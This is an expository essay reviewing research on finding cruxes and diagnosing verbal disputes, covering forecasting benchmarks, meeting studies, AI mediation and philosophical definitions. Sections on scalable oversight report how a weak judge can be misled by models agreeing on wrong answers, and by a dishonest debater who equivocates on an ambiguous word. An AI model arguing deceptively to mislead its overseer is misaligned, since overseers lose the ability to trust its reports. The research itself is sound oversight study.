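*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The price of a bet serves as the public's probability that the event will happen. For each question, each model received up to ten news articles and wrote one crux that should be settled within a given period of up to 30 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the news to decide whether the answer to the crux was yes or no and when it became known. Human checkers agreed with its answer and date 92.6% of the time.

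To score a crux, the researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before that moment (*p*) with the average in the 24 hours after it (*p*′). They could not calculate the value of information for a single crux, because nobody sees how the price would have moved if the answer had been different. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

*p*′ log<sub>2</sub>(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)]

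A move from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 scores 0.28 bits, as before, and a crux that nobody could settle scores zero. Averaged over many cruxes, the score estimates the average value of information, provided that prices are accurate and don't drift predictably up or down. The score is also positive when news makes people less certain. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the crux scores 0.74 bits.

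| Model | Average score (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 |
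| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 |

The random-timing baseline is the average score of a crux settled at a random hour in the period. Only the top three models beat it by a statistically significant margin. The best score possible in hindsight is about eight times Claude Opus 4.6's, but no model could be expected to reach it, because some of the largest price movements were surprises or noise.

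Across eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks of general ability. So the scores aren't just noise, but a correlation across so few models doesn't show that the scores measure a distinct skill of finding cruxes.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes were useful by having three other models forecast the Polymarket questions with and without a crux and its answer. Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes lowered the forecasters' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only a little, although its score was nearly as high. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes asked about announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence about what will happen.

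The content of a crux affects its score only by determining when the researchers read the market price. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. When French authorities announced two arrests, the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43. Five models had written cruxes that an arrest would settle, and each scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 had asked whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. Its crux scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted.

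A vague question can do well for the same reason. Another market was on whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's question was whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting its activities, while Llama 3.3 70B's was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. The same announcement settled both questions, and both scored 0.50 bits. An irrelevant question settled at that hour would have scored the same. Averaging over 293 questions reduces the effect of such coincidences, but the benchmark still partly tests whether a model can guess when news will break.

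### Whether models can predict their own cruxes

A market price can show that a question matters, but not whether it is the point on which two particular people differ. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, studied the points of difference themselves, using repeated answers from a model in place of people. They had a model forecast the same event several times and looked for the questions on which its forecasts took different sides. They compared three ways of finding these cruxes:

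- A model predicts the cruxes in advance, before seeing any forecast.
- A model reads one finished forecast and extracts the cruxes from it.
- A model compares many forecasts in pairs and lists the factual questions on which each pair differs.

Reber and colleagues treated the third method as the standard for judging the other two. They used 59 games from March Madness, an American college basketball tournament, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each game, GPT-5.4 nano made nine forecasts from a fixed set of scouting reports and predicted the cruxes using the same reports. For each Metaculus event, GPT-5 nano made about 30 forecasts, running new web searches each time. GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes for these events from the question alone.

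To compare the lists, Reber and colleagues count two cruxes as the same when the same evidence would settle both. "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" and "Will it have peaked by then?" are the same crux, although the answers are opposite. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two cruxes are the same. In CruxBench, when two models wrote very similar cruxes that both included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time.

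They applied this rule at three levels of strictness. At the strictest, two cruxes match if they are the same question. At the middle level, which they used for their main results, two cruxes match if settling one would settle the other. At the loosest, they match if settling either would end the same dispute. For example, whether most new cars will be electric in ten years and whether oil demand will have peaked by then are different questions. But if two forecasters disagree about oil only because they disagree about electric cars, settling either question would end their dispute, so the two cruxes match at the loosest level.

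A model scored how well each pair of cruxes matched, and a program grouped the matching ones into clusters. The overlap between two lists is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both. Since this depends on the sizes of the clusters, the researchers compared it with a permutation baseline, in which they kept the clusters fixed and shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes in each list, for example, a cluster of two has a 51% chance of containing one from each list after shuffling, while a cluster of one has no chance.

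| Source | Method | Overlap with cruxes from many forecasts | Permutation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March Madness | Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| March Madness | Read from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | Predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | Read from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes predicted in advance overlapped with the actual ones less than expected by chance in both sources, and in 55 of the 59 games. Cruxes read from one forecast came much closer to the baseline. In the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually differed over matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

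The chance baseline is the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool of cruxes, so two lists about different things will normally fall below it. "Less than chance" therefore does not mean that the models would have done better by guessing. The lists differed partly in how specific their cruxes were. When the researchers asked the model to be as specific as the forecasts, the shortfall in March Madness shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The shortfall remained at all three levels of strictness and, for March Madness, with three other families of models.

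These results are weaker evidence about which cruxes matter. Every crux counts equally, so missing a trivial one is penalized as much as missing one that would reverse the forecast. The GPT models that predicted the basketball cruxes and wrote the forecasts were also small. The researchers chose the wording of the matching rule by how well the results agreed with another model's judgements, and nobody had compared those judgements with human ones.

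A model could do well at this task and still be bad at diagnosing verbal disputes. The prompt for comparing forecasts specifies a question about "an objective, verifiable fact", which steers the model away from differences in meaning. The forecasts also concern events such as who wins a game, which leave little room for two people to mean different things. For verbal disputes, the loosest version of the matching rule looks most useful. "What does the contract mean by 'reliable'?" and "Does the contract limit total downtime or the length of each outage?" are different questions, but answering either could end the same argument.

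### Why value of information misses verbal disputes

Suppose Amir and Beth agree about the outage and both use "reliable" as their contract does, but they disagree about what the contract says. Amir is 99% sure that the service was reliable under the contract, and Beth is 99% sure that it was not. They settle the argument by opening the contract.

The contract contains no information about the outage, so reading it doesn't change Amir and Beth's probabilities for any question about what happened to the service, such as how long it was down. The value of information is therefore zero. A test that scored cruxes this way would give no credit to a model that had found exactly what they needed to look up.

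U could instead be the disputed sentence, "The service was reliable last month", with "reliable" meaning what it means in the contract. Amir gives this a probability of 0.99 and Beth 0.01. The contract will make both of them certain, but each is nearly certain already, so each expects to learn only *H*(0.99), or about 0.08 bits. By this measure, a question that completely resolves their dispute has less than a third of the value of the question in the earlier example, where one person moved from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn, which is often very little in a heated argument.

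### How far a crux closes the gap

The alternative is to measure how much closer the two parties would be once they knew the answer. Let *a* and *b* be their probabilities for the disputed sentence, with subscripts 1 and 0 for what these would become after a "yes" or a "no" to the crux, and let *r* be the probability of a "yes". The expected reduction in the gap is

|*a* − *b*| − [*r* |*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + (1 − *r*) |*a*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>|]

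Amir and Beth start 98 percentage points apart. Whatever the contract says, they will then agree, so the crux closes the whole gap.

News can also inform two forecasters without bringing them closer together. Suppose one gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3. Both think an upcoming piece of news is equally likely to raise their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.5 or lower them to 0.5 and 0.1. The news would give each of them about 0.15 bits of information about the event on average, but they would still be 40 points apart either way.

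A person's expected future probability is the same as their present one. So if two people agree about how likely each answer is, and the same person will be more confident whichever answer turns out to be true, the expected gap between them cannot shrink. For a question to bring them closer, they usually have to disagree about its answer, which is why the definition of a crux requires the parties to differ on it. Amir and Beth, for example, disagree strongly about what the contract says.

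The designer of a constructed dispute can work out how much of the gap each question would close. The table uses three of the original disputes between Amir and Beth. It considers only the meanings and beliefs that Amir or Beth holds, and treats these as equally likely to prevail.

| Type | Settling what "reliable" means | Settling what happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal dispute | 100% | 0% |
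| Substantive dispute | 0% | 100% |
| Partly verbal dispute | 50% | 50% |

In the partly verbal dispute, each question has one answer that would end the disagreement and one that would not. Settling both questions resolves the disagreement completely, so a model should get full marks only if it names both.

One weakness of the measure as a test score is that a model can close any gap by repeating the dispute as a question. For example, "Was the service reliable?" would completely settle a dispute about whether the service was reliable, if somebody could answer it. Value of information has the same problem, which is why CruxBench requires each crux to be settled before the main question. In a test of verbal disputes, the designer should reject a crux that uses the disputed word, unless it asks what the word means.

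The other weakness appears in verbal agreements. Amir and Beth both call the service reliable, but they would disagree if they meant the same thing by "reliable". There is no gap between their answers at first, and a good question opens one by settling the word's meaning, so it gets a negative score. For these items, the designer should reward a model for finding a question that reveals the disagreement.

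### The measure applied to AI risk

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this kind on a real dispute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study. They recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) and 11 who were sceptical. At the start, the median probability was 25% in the worried group and 0.1% among the sceptics. The participants proposed cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030, and estimated how likely a "yes" was on each and how it would change their forecast. The researchers calculated the forecast that a "no" would imply.

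They call their measure the *value of discrimination*. It is the expected fall in disagreement, where the disagreement between probabilities *a* and *b* is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) × [log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*b*/(1 − *b*))]

The measure is the sum of what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because many of the sceptics' probabilities were tiny, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The two sides also disagree about how likely the crux is, so the researchers combine their estimates using the geometric mean of the odds.

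In an invented example, Alice is 99% sure that AI will reach human-level general intelligence and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Alice puts the risk of disaster at 60% whether or not it does. Bob puts it at 60% if it does and 0.4% if it doesn't, which is about 1% overall. Their disagreement, *D*, is 1.28 using base-10 logarithms. It would fall to zero if such an AI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. Their combined probability that it will arrive is 50%, so the expected *D* is about 0.77. The value of discrimination is about 0.52, or 40% of the original disagreement.

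None of the real cruxes came close to that for the typical pair. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair that the researchers use to illustrate it, the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael, the figures were:

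| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of "yes" | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a "yes" is 22.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. The 5.35% is the fall in *D*, which they seem to have applied to the gap in points. Averaging the last two gaps instead gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. By either figure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after the question, and most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried after a "no".

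Another question scored very differently on the two measures. The question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. It had the highest value of information for the concerned group among questions due to be settled by then, but the worst value of discrimination of all the questions. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would move to 15% after a "yes" or about 34% after a "no". Claire, a sceptic, put it at practically zero and would not move. Riley gave "yes" a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. These combine to about 5%, so the expected gap between their risk estimates grows from 30 points to about 33.

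That result depends on how one combines the two estimates. If Riley's 20% is right, the expected gap stays at 30 points. Anyone who scores a model's cruxes this way should report the result under each party's probability as well as the combined one.

The measure also assumes that people can correctly predict how they would react to an answer. A survey of scientists who had carried out joint studies with their opponents gives some reason to doubt this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. In a test with simulated parties, the designer can instead give the parties the answer and ask for their probabilities again.

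Finally, the parties may understand the crux differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that only technically counts. One participant complained that their forecast "varies massively with what exactly is required to trigger 'resist shutdown'". Two people could therefore give different probabilities for the crux and appear to have found the source of their disagreement, when they have only started a second verbal dispute. Before asking for probabilities, a tester can check for this by asking both parties whether specific cases count as resisting shutdown, such as an AI that delays a shutdown to finish saving a file.

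## Trials with people and models who disagree

The people in a conversation know what they meant by their words, but a transcript often doesn't show it. One way to check a model's diagnosis is therefore to ask them whether it is right. *Illusion of Alignment*, by the team that built the IoA-Suite benchmark, did this with 43 participants in 18 real working meetings.

### Eighteen real meetings

The meetings lasted between 9 and 90 minutes and covered subjects such as machine learning, medical AI and software engineering. The participants were already working together on what they discussed. Three models read each anonymised transcript, and each wrote a set of multiple-choice questions meant to reveal hidden disagreements. The models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 and IoA-Prober-8B, the small model the team had trained on artificial dialogues. Every participant answered all three sets alone, without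 knowing which model had written each one.

The participants then saw which questions had drawn different answers. They labelled each one as a genuine disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved, or as invalid, for much the same reasons that the benchmark's filter rejects questions. The researchers counted a question as valid if at least one participant did, and also reported results under two stricter rules. The first row below is calculated from their published rates.

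| | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that drew different answers (all meetings) | 34 | 36 | 55 |
| Confirmed by at least one participant (per meeting) | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| Confirmed by a majority (per meeting) | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Confirmed by everyone (per meeting) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Pooled recall | 31.0% | 37.9% | 52.9% |
| Votes for the best set | 7 | 9 | 27 |

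IoA-Prober-8B's lead over GPT-5.4 is statistically significant under all three rules. IoA-Prober-8B led because it asked more questions that split the participants. The participants confirmed about 94% of such questions from either model.

Nobody knows how many hidden disagreements the meetings contained, so the researchers calculated recall from the disagreements the three models had found. GPT-5.4 merged the 116 confirmed items into 87 distinct disagreements, of which IoA-Prober-8B had found 46, GPT-5.4 33 and Qwen3-8B 27. These counts add up to 106, so at least 68 of the 87 were each found by only one model. With so little overlap, there are probably many disagreements that none of the models found, and IoA-Prober-8B's true recall is probably well below the calculated 52.9%.

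Of the confirmed items, 18.1% were definitional, or about one per meeting across all three models, counting duplicates. Differences over the standard for meeting a goal (31.9%) and over how to do a task (20.7%) were more common. The published breakdown pools the three models, so readers can't tell from it which model was best at finding differences in meaning.

### What the participants can confirm

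If a product manager says that by "redundant output" she meant duplicate cases, nobody is in a better position to know. If two colleagues choose different answers, and everyone in the meeting agrees that they had left the point unresolved, the disagreement is very probably real. This happened with 22 of the 55 IoA-Prober-8B questions that drew different answers.

Confirmation by a single participant is weaker evidence, and it is easier to get when more people take part. If three participants each accepted 60% of questions independently, 94% of questions would be accepted by at least one of them. The researchers preferred this rule because a hidden disagreement may be recognisable only to the person with the unusual interpretation. That reason is fair, but the rule makes a high confirmation rate less impressive. Even Qwen3-8B, the weakest model on the benchmark, reached 88%.

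A question can also create the disagreement it seems to reveal. Suppose a team agrees to "finalise the report", and nobody has thought about whether this includes the appendix. If a questionnaire makes them choose, one may say yes and another no, and both may sincerely feel they had meant this all along. The study had no control set that could show how often this happens, such as questions written by a model that knew only the topic of the meeting.

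Participants may also choose different options because they interpret the options differently, in which case the question has caused a verbal dispute. They could label such a question invalid, but only if they noticed the problem.

The participants only had to confirm that a difference existed, which is easier than explaining what their colleagues had meant. The study ended with a survey, so it doesn't show whether anyone understood a colleague better afterwards or worked differently as a result.

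The researchers did measure an effect on results when the parties were AI agents. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions, each agent starts with different private information. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents got 16 decisions right after an ordinary discussion. Asking them to look for hidden disagreements themselves added more than seven rounds of discussion on average but raised the total only to 17. Questions from IoA-Prober-8B added fewer than two rounds and raised it to 23, while questions from an untrained Qwen3-8B added about as much discussion and raised it to 18. The content of the questions therefore seems to matter more than the amount of extra discussion, although the difference between 23 and 18 is small. The agents' main problem was that they knew different things, so this is weak evidence about whether clarifying words helps.

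### Two models that may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models look for the crux of their own disagreements. They wanted to help a weak judge, human or machine, supervise models that know more than it does. The best-known proposal for this is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. In their alternative, disagreement resolution, the models work together:

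1. Two models answer a question independently, and the procedure continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies a crux, which can be a disputed premise, a step of reasoning or a smaller question.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the transcript and gives a final answer.

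The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the judges and three sets of questions.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
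| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge with two independent explanations | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution scored 12.9 points higher than debate, but debate was a weak baseline. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, and showing the judge two explanations from models that had never interacted scored 57.0%. Always trusting the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, though the judge would have to know which model was stronger.

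A second test removed that advantage by using questions that each model got right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% over the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, so overall the discussion helped the models find the right answer.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The judge had very little to do with these scores. Let *T* be the share of questions on which both models end up with the right answer, *D* the share on which they still disagree, and *q* the chance that the judge then picks correctly. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

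*T* + *qD*

The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, so *D* was tiny. When they agreed, GPT-4o mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy was therefore almost equal to *T*, and nearly all of its errors occurred when both models had agreed on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

The problem was worst for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets. Judges scored about 38% after disagreement resolution, but about 57% after reading two independent explanations. In roughly three out of five cases, a model that started with the right answer was talked out of it. The models' stated confidence gave little warning, because it was often high when they switched to a wrong answer or kept one.

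These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a correct answer. But the researchers could only detect this problem because the questions had factual answers they could look up. If two models argue on behalf of Amir and Beth about whether the online service was "reliable", one may concede that it was, even though neither has pointed out that Amir and Beth mean different things by the word. That would end the models' disagreement, but Beth may be no more satisfied than before. Two models could also agree too quickly that a partly verbal dispute is "just about definitions". An examiner who counted agreements would record both cases as successes.

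Jiang and colleagues scored the final answers, so the 62.1% also doesn't measure how often the models found the crux. A pair of models can reach the right answer after discussing the wrong crux. A crux in the paper's sense could be a difference over a definition, but the results don't show how often it was.

### Debaters who exploit an ambiguous word

Ambiguous words cause trouble in debates too. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles, with one debater honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong answer by any argument that might work. In the early, loosely structured debates, clever and motivated judges could not reliably tell who was right, even after about an hour. When the researchers made the debaters focus on one small claim at a time, the dishonest debater often escaped by reinterpreting a word.

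For example, the prime numbers up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater says that there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges either half, the debater lists the primes in that half, which are 2, 3 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second. Both halves are true if "between" includes both ends, but then the total counts 5 twice. If "between" is read so that 5 counts only once, one of the halves is false.

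In the physics debates, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" caused the same problem, because the iceberg contained a bubble of air that might or might not count as part of it. The honest debater had to explain the switch in meaning to a judge who was new to the subject, within a tight word limit. Penalising every ambiguous statement would not have worked, because honest debaters make them too.

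The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater asks what "between" means, and a copy of the opponent answers without having seen which half is under attack. The answer shows where the error is if it is consistent, and exposes the trick if it is not. An AI system can be copied this way, but human debaters had to imitate copying by replaying the debate from an earlier point. Cross-examination seemed to help in several cases, but the work was exploratory and did not measure how often it succeeded.

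This trick is equivocation, whereas both speakers in a verbal dispute may be honest and consistent. But people in a real dispute can also shift towards whichever meaning suits them, so a mediator should ask what they mean before they know which meaning will help them. For example, if Beth gets a refund for any month in which the service was not "reliable", she should say what she means by the word before anyone opens the outage log.

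### Mediation that measures agreement

The largest trial of AI mediation between people tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the winning statement. The members write criticisms of it, and the system produces a revised statement.

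*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest: participants chose the system's statements in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, but not after discussion without a mediator.

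These results measure approval and agreement, which a group can reach without its members understanding each other. Suppose the members all endorse "Young people should have a real say in local decisions". One may mean a vote, and another a yearly meeting with the council. The statement would still do well on every reported measure, including clarity, because two people can both find a sentence clear and read it differently. The system might favour such wording, since it selects statements that it predicts everyone will rank highly. The members' criticisms could expose the difference, but they have few chances to notice it because they never talk to each other directly.

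In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements, although the statements in the small groups were informative. They also suggest that AI could ask participants clarifying questions before a discussion, which might reveal differences in meaning if the system compared the answers.

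Other systems map disagreement instead of writing a statement that everyone can accept. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is in this way. Pol.is users vote on short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. The map shows which statements divide people, but it doesn't show whether they voted differently because they read a statement differently.

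In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation in a heated dispute between a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a negative review of the other. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people to play the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each pair had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator, or an AI mediator built from two GPT-5 models.

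The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones, and they suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that they helped parties with different priorities find better deals. To score a deal, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, and then counted how many points the seller had secured. The buyer's priorities were fixed in advance. A seller who cares most about the buyer's review can do well by giving a refund if the buyer removes the review.

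The instructions to the mediators listed miscommunication as one reason to intervene, so some mediators may have clarified what the parties meant. The scores would not reflect this unless it led to a better deal or a calmer conversation. Both sides can also earn many points by trading a refund for a deleted review while they still disagree about what the listing said. That is often a good way to settle a dispute over a jersey, but it is not evidence that a mediator can diagnose the dispute.

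### A chatbot for finding double cruxes

The Double Crux Bot, a GPT-based chatbot for Slack and Discord, had the more relevant aim of helping two users look for a double crux. In the example in *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, two colleagues disagree about whether their organisation should adopt a code of conduct. One thinks a code without enforcement could do harm, and the other thinks it would improve the culture anyway. The bot might lead them to ask whether such a code needs enforcement.

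The bot's developers recommended it for people building something together and warned that it was less useful for conflicts of interest, personal values, and very technical or abstract topics. They asked users for feedback, but the announcement contains no evaluation. They stopped hosting the bot in May 2025 and no longer maintain it, though the code is still available.

The bot's method was also poorly suited to verbal disputes, because it assumes that one participant believes a claim and the other believes its negation. When Amir says the service was reliable and Beth says it wasn't, this assumption is false, because the claim she denies is not the one he makes. A better version would ask each user what would count as an example of the disputed word, and look for a crux only after comparing their answers.

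### What a good trial would measure

A mediator should leave people with an accurate view of their disagreement, which may be larger or smaller than they thought. A trial should therefore mainly measure whether the parties correctly report what they still disagree about after clarification.

The rate of agreement can be a very misleading substitute. Suppose two mediators each work with 100 pairs of people. In each group, 40 pairs have no dispute left once they understand each other, and the other 60 still have one.

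| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no dispute left who say so | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Pairs with a dispute left who say so | 10 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Pairs who say that they agree | 90% | 42% |
| Pairs who are right about whether they agree | 50% | 90% |

A trial that counted agreements would strongly favour mediator A, who has persuaded 50 pairs that a real dispute was only a misunderstanding.

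To score the reports, the tester needs to know what the parties disagree about. The tester can recruit people to play Amir and Beth and give each a private briefing that includes what they have seen of the outages and several past months that they regard as reliable or unreliable. They then argue with no help, with a mediator that only keeps the conversation calm, or with a model that offers a diagnosis. The calming mediator serves as a control, because people may understand each other better simply after a longer or friendlier talk.

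The briefings can't be the only answer key, because the players may change their minds as they talk. After the discussion, each player should privately say how long the outages lasted and judge whether some new months were reliable. The tester can tell from these answers whether the players still differ over the facts, the word, both or neither. Each player also writes down what the two still disagree about and predicts the other's answers. The same method works for people in a real dispute if the tester can find suitable questions that avoid the disputed word.

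The trial should include pairs who seem to agree at the start but use the word differently. If the mediator does well, these pairs will discover that they disagree and report more disagreement at the end than at the beginning. A study that measured only convergence would count that as a failure.

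## Why experts disagree about which disputes are verbal

In a 2010 World Cup quarter-final, the Uruguayan footballer Luis Suárez stopped a last-minute Ghana goal with his hand. Almotahari (2019) recalls philosophy students and staff arguing heatedly about whether this was "cheating". Some people there thought the dispute was merely verbal, because both sides should have agreed that the act was cheap and not quite sportsmanlike. The people arguing presumably thought it was more than verbal. If a test designer had asked everyone in the room to label the dispute for an answer key, the labels would have conflicted, even though everyone had relevant training in philosophy.

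Experts give conflicting labels partly because they define "verbal dispute" differently. On Chalmers's broad definition, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about meaning, but there are several competing definitions.

### Three rival accounts

Eli Hirsch had a friend who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005), Hirsch uses a three-step test to determine whether such a dispute is verbal.

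1. Imagine a community just like ours, except that everyone accepts the disputed sentences that one party accepts. Imagine another such community for the other party.
2. Work out what the words mean in each community, choosing meanings that make its members' shared statements true or at least reasonable. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.
3. If each party's sentences are true in its own community's language, the dispute is verbal.

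Everybody in the friend's community calls a glass a cup. It would be strange if they were all constantly wrong about what is in front of them, so "cup" in their language must apply to glasses too. Their sentences are therefore true, and the only question left is which community speaks ordinary English.

Charity doesn't make every dispute verbal. Another friend of Hirsch's believes that a ball thrown into the air lands much faster than it left the hand. A community that agreed with him would take the claim back after a few experiments. If we interpreted their words so that the claim had been true all along, they would be wrong to take it back, so the dispute is substantive. Hirsch thinks most disputes outside philosophy are substantive too. Nobody knows, for example, how to interpret both sides of an argument about extraterrestrial life as speaking the truth.

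Carrie Jenkins's definition concerns the two speakers rather than imaginary communities. A dispute is "merely verbal" if the parties are sincere, do not disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to disagree because they use some language differently (quoted in Miller 2022, *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*). The definition doesn't mention stakes, so a dispute over "reliable" can be merely verbal even if a refund depends on it. Jenkins also doesn't require that the parties be able to resolve the dispute by rewording it. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, agrees with Chalmers on this point, holding that a merely verbal dispute should be easy to resolve once somebody has noticed it.

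Miller accepts most of Jenkins's definition but finds "subject matter" too vague. In his main example, friends are discussing American election results. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan replies that it was 69.8%. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan means the Hawaiian one, and both are right. Whether they are talking about the same subject matter depends on how broadly it is described.

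Miller therefore uses the idea of *common ground*, which comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A claim is common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, believes that the others accept it, and so on. For Miller, a dispute is merely verbal if both speakers' claims are already common ground, the speakers fail to notice this because they use language differently, and they are not arguing about language itself. An argument over whether "It literally blew my mind" is correct English is therefore not merely verbal, even though it is about a word.

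This is more precise, but it requires a lot of the speakers. Aidan and Evan both know the two results, but the results are common ground only if each also believes that the other accepts them. If Evan believed that Aidan knew the Hawaiian result, she would have less reason to correct him. Miller suggests that she thinks he misspoke. That could be true, but a transcript would rarely show it.

### A case that divides them

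Suppose Beth privately agrees with Amir that their online service was reliable, because it ran for more than 99.9% of the month. For practice, she argues the opposite and points to the 25-minute outage. Neither of them notices that her argument works only if "reliable" rules out long outages. Hirsch and Chalmers do not discuss this case or the one in the pub, so the table shows the result of applying their definitions to both.

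| Account | Beth plays devil's advocate | Aidan and Evan in the pub |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | Verbal | Apparently not verbal |
| Jenkins | Not merely verbal | Merely verbal if "subject matter" is flexible enough |
| Miller | Merely verbal | Merely verbal |
| Chalmers | Depends on which formulation one uses | Verbal if they differ about the meaning of "the election" |

Beth's motives don't matter to Hirsch, because a community that sincerely said what she says would be speaking the truth in its own language. Aidan and Evan, however, seem to speak the same language and differ only about which election they are discussing.

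Jenkins doesn't count Beth's dispute as merely verbal because Beth is insincere, but adds that it would have been if Beth had meant what she said. Miller thinks it is simpler to count Beth as sincere, since she accepts her claim for the purposes of the conversation. His own example is less convincing. In it, a teacher who doesn't believe in universals (roughly, properties that many things can share) defends their existence to make a student think. Miller has to assume that the student also accepts, for that conversation, that universals exist, which makes it hard to see what they are arguing about.

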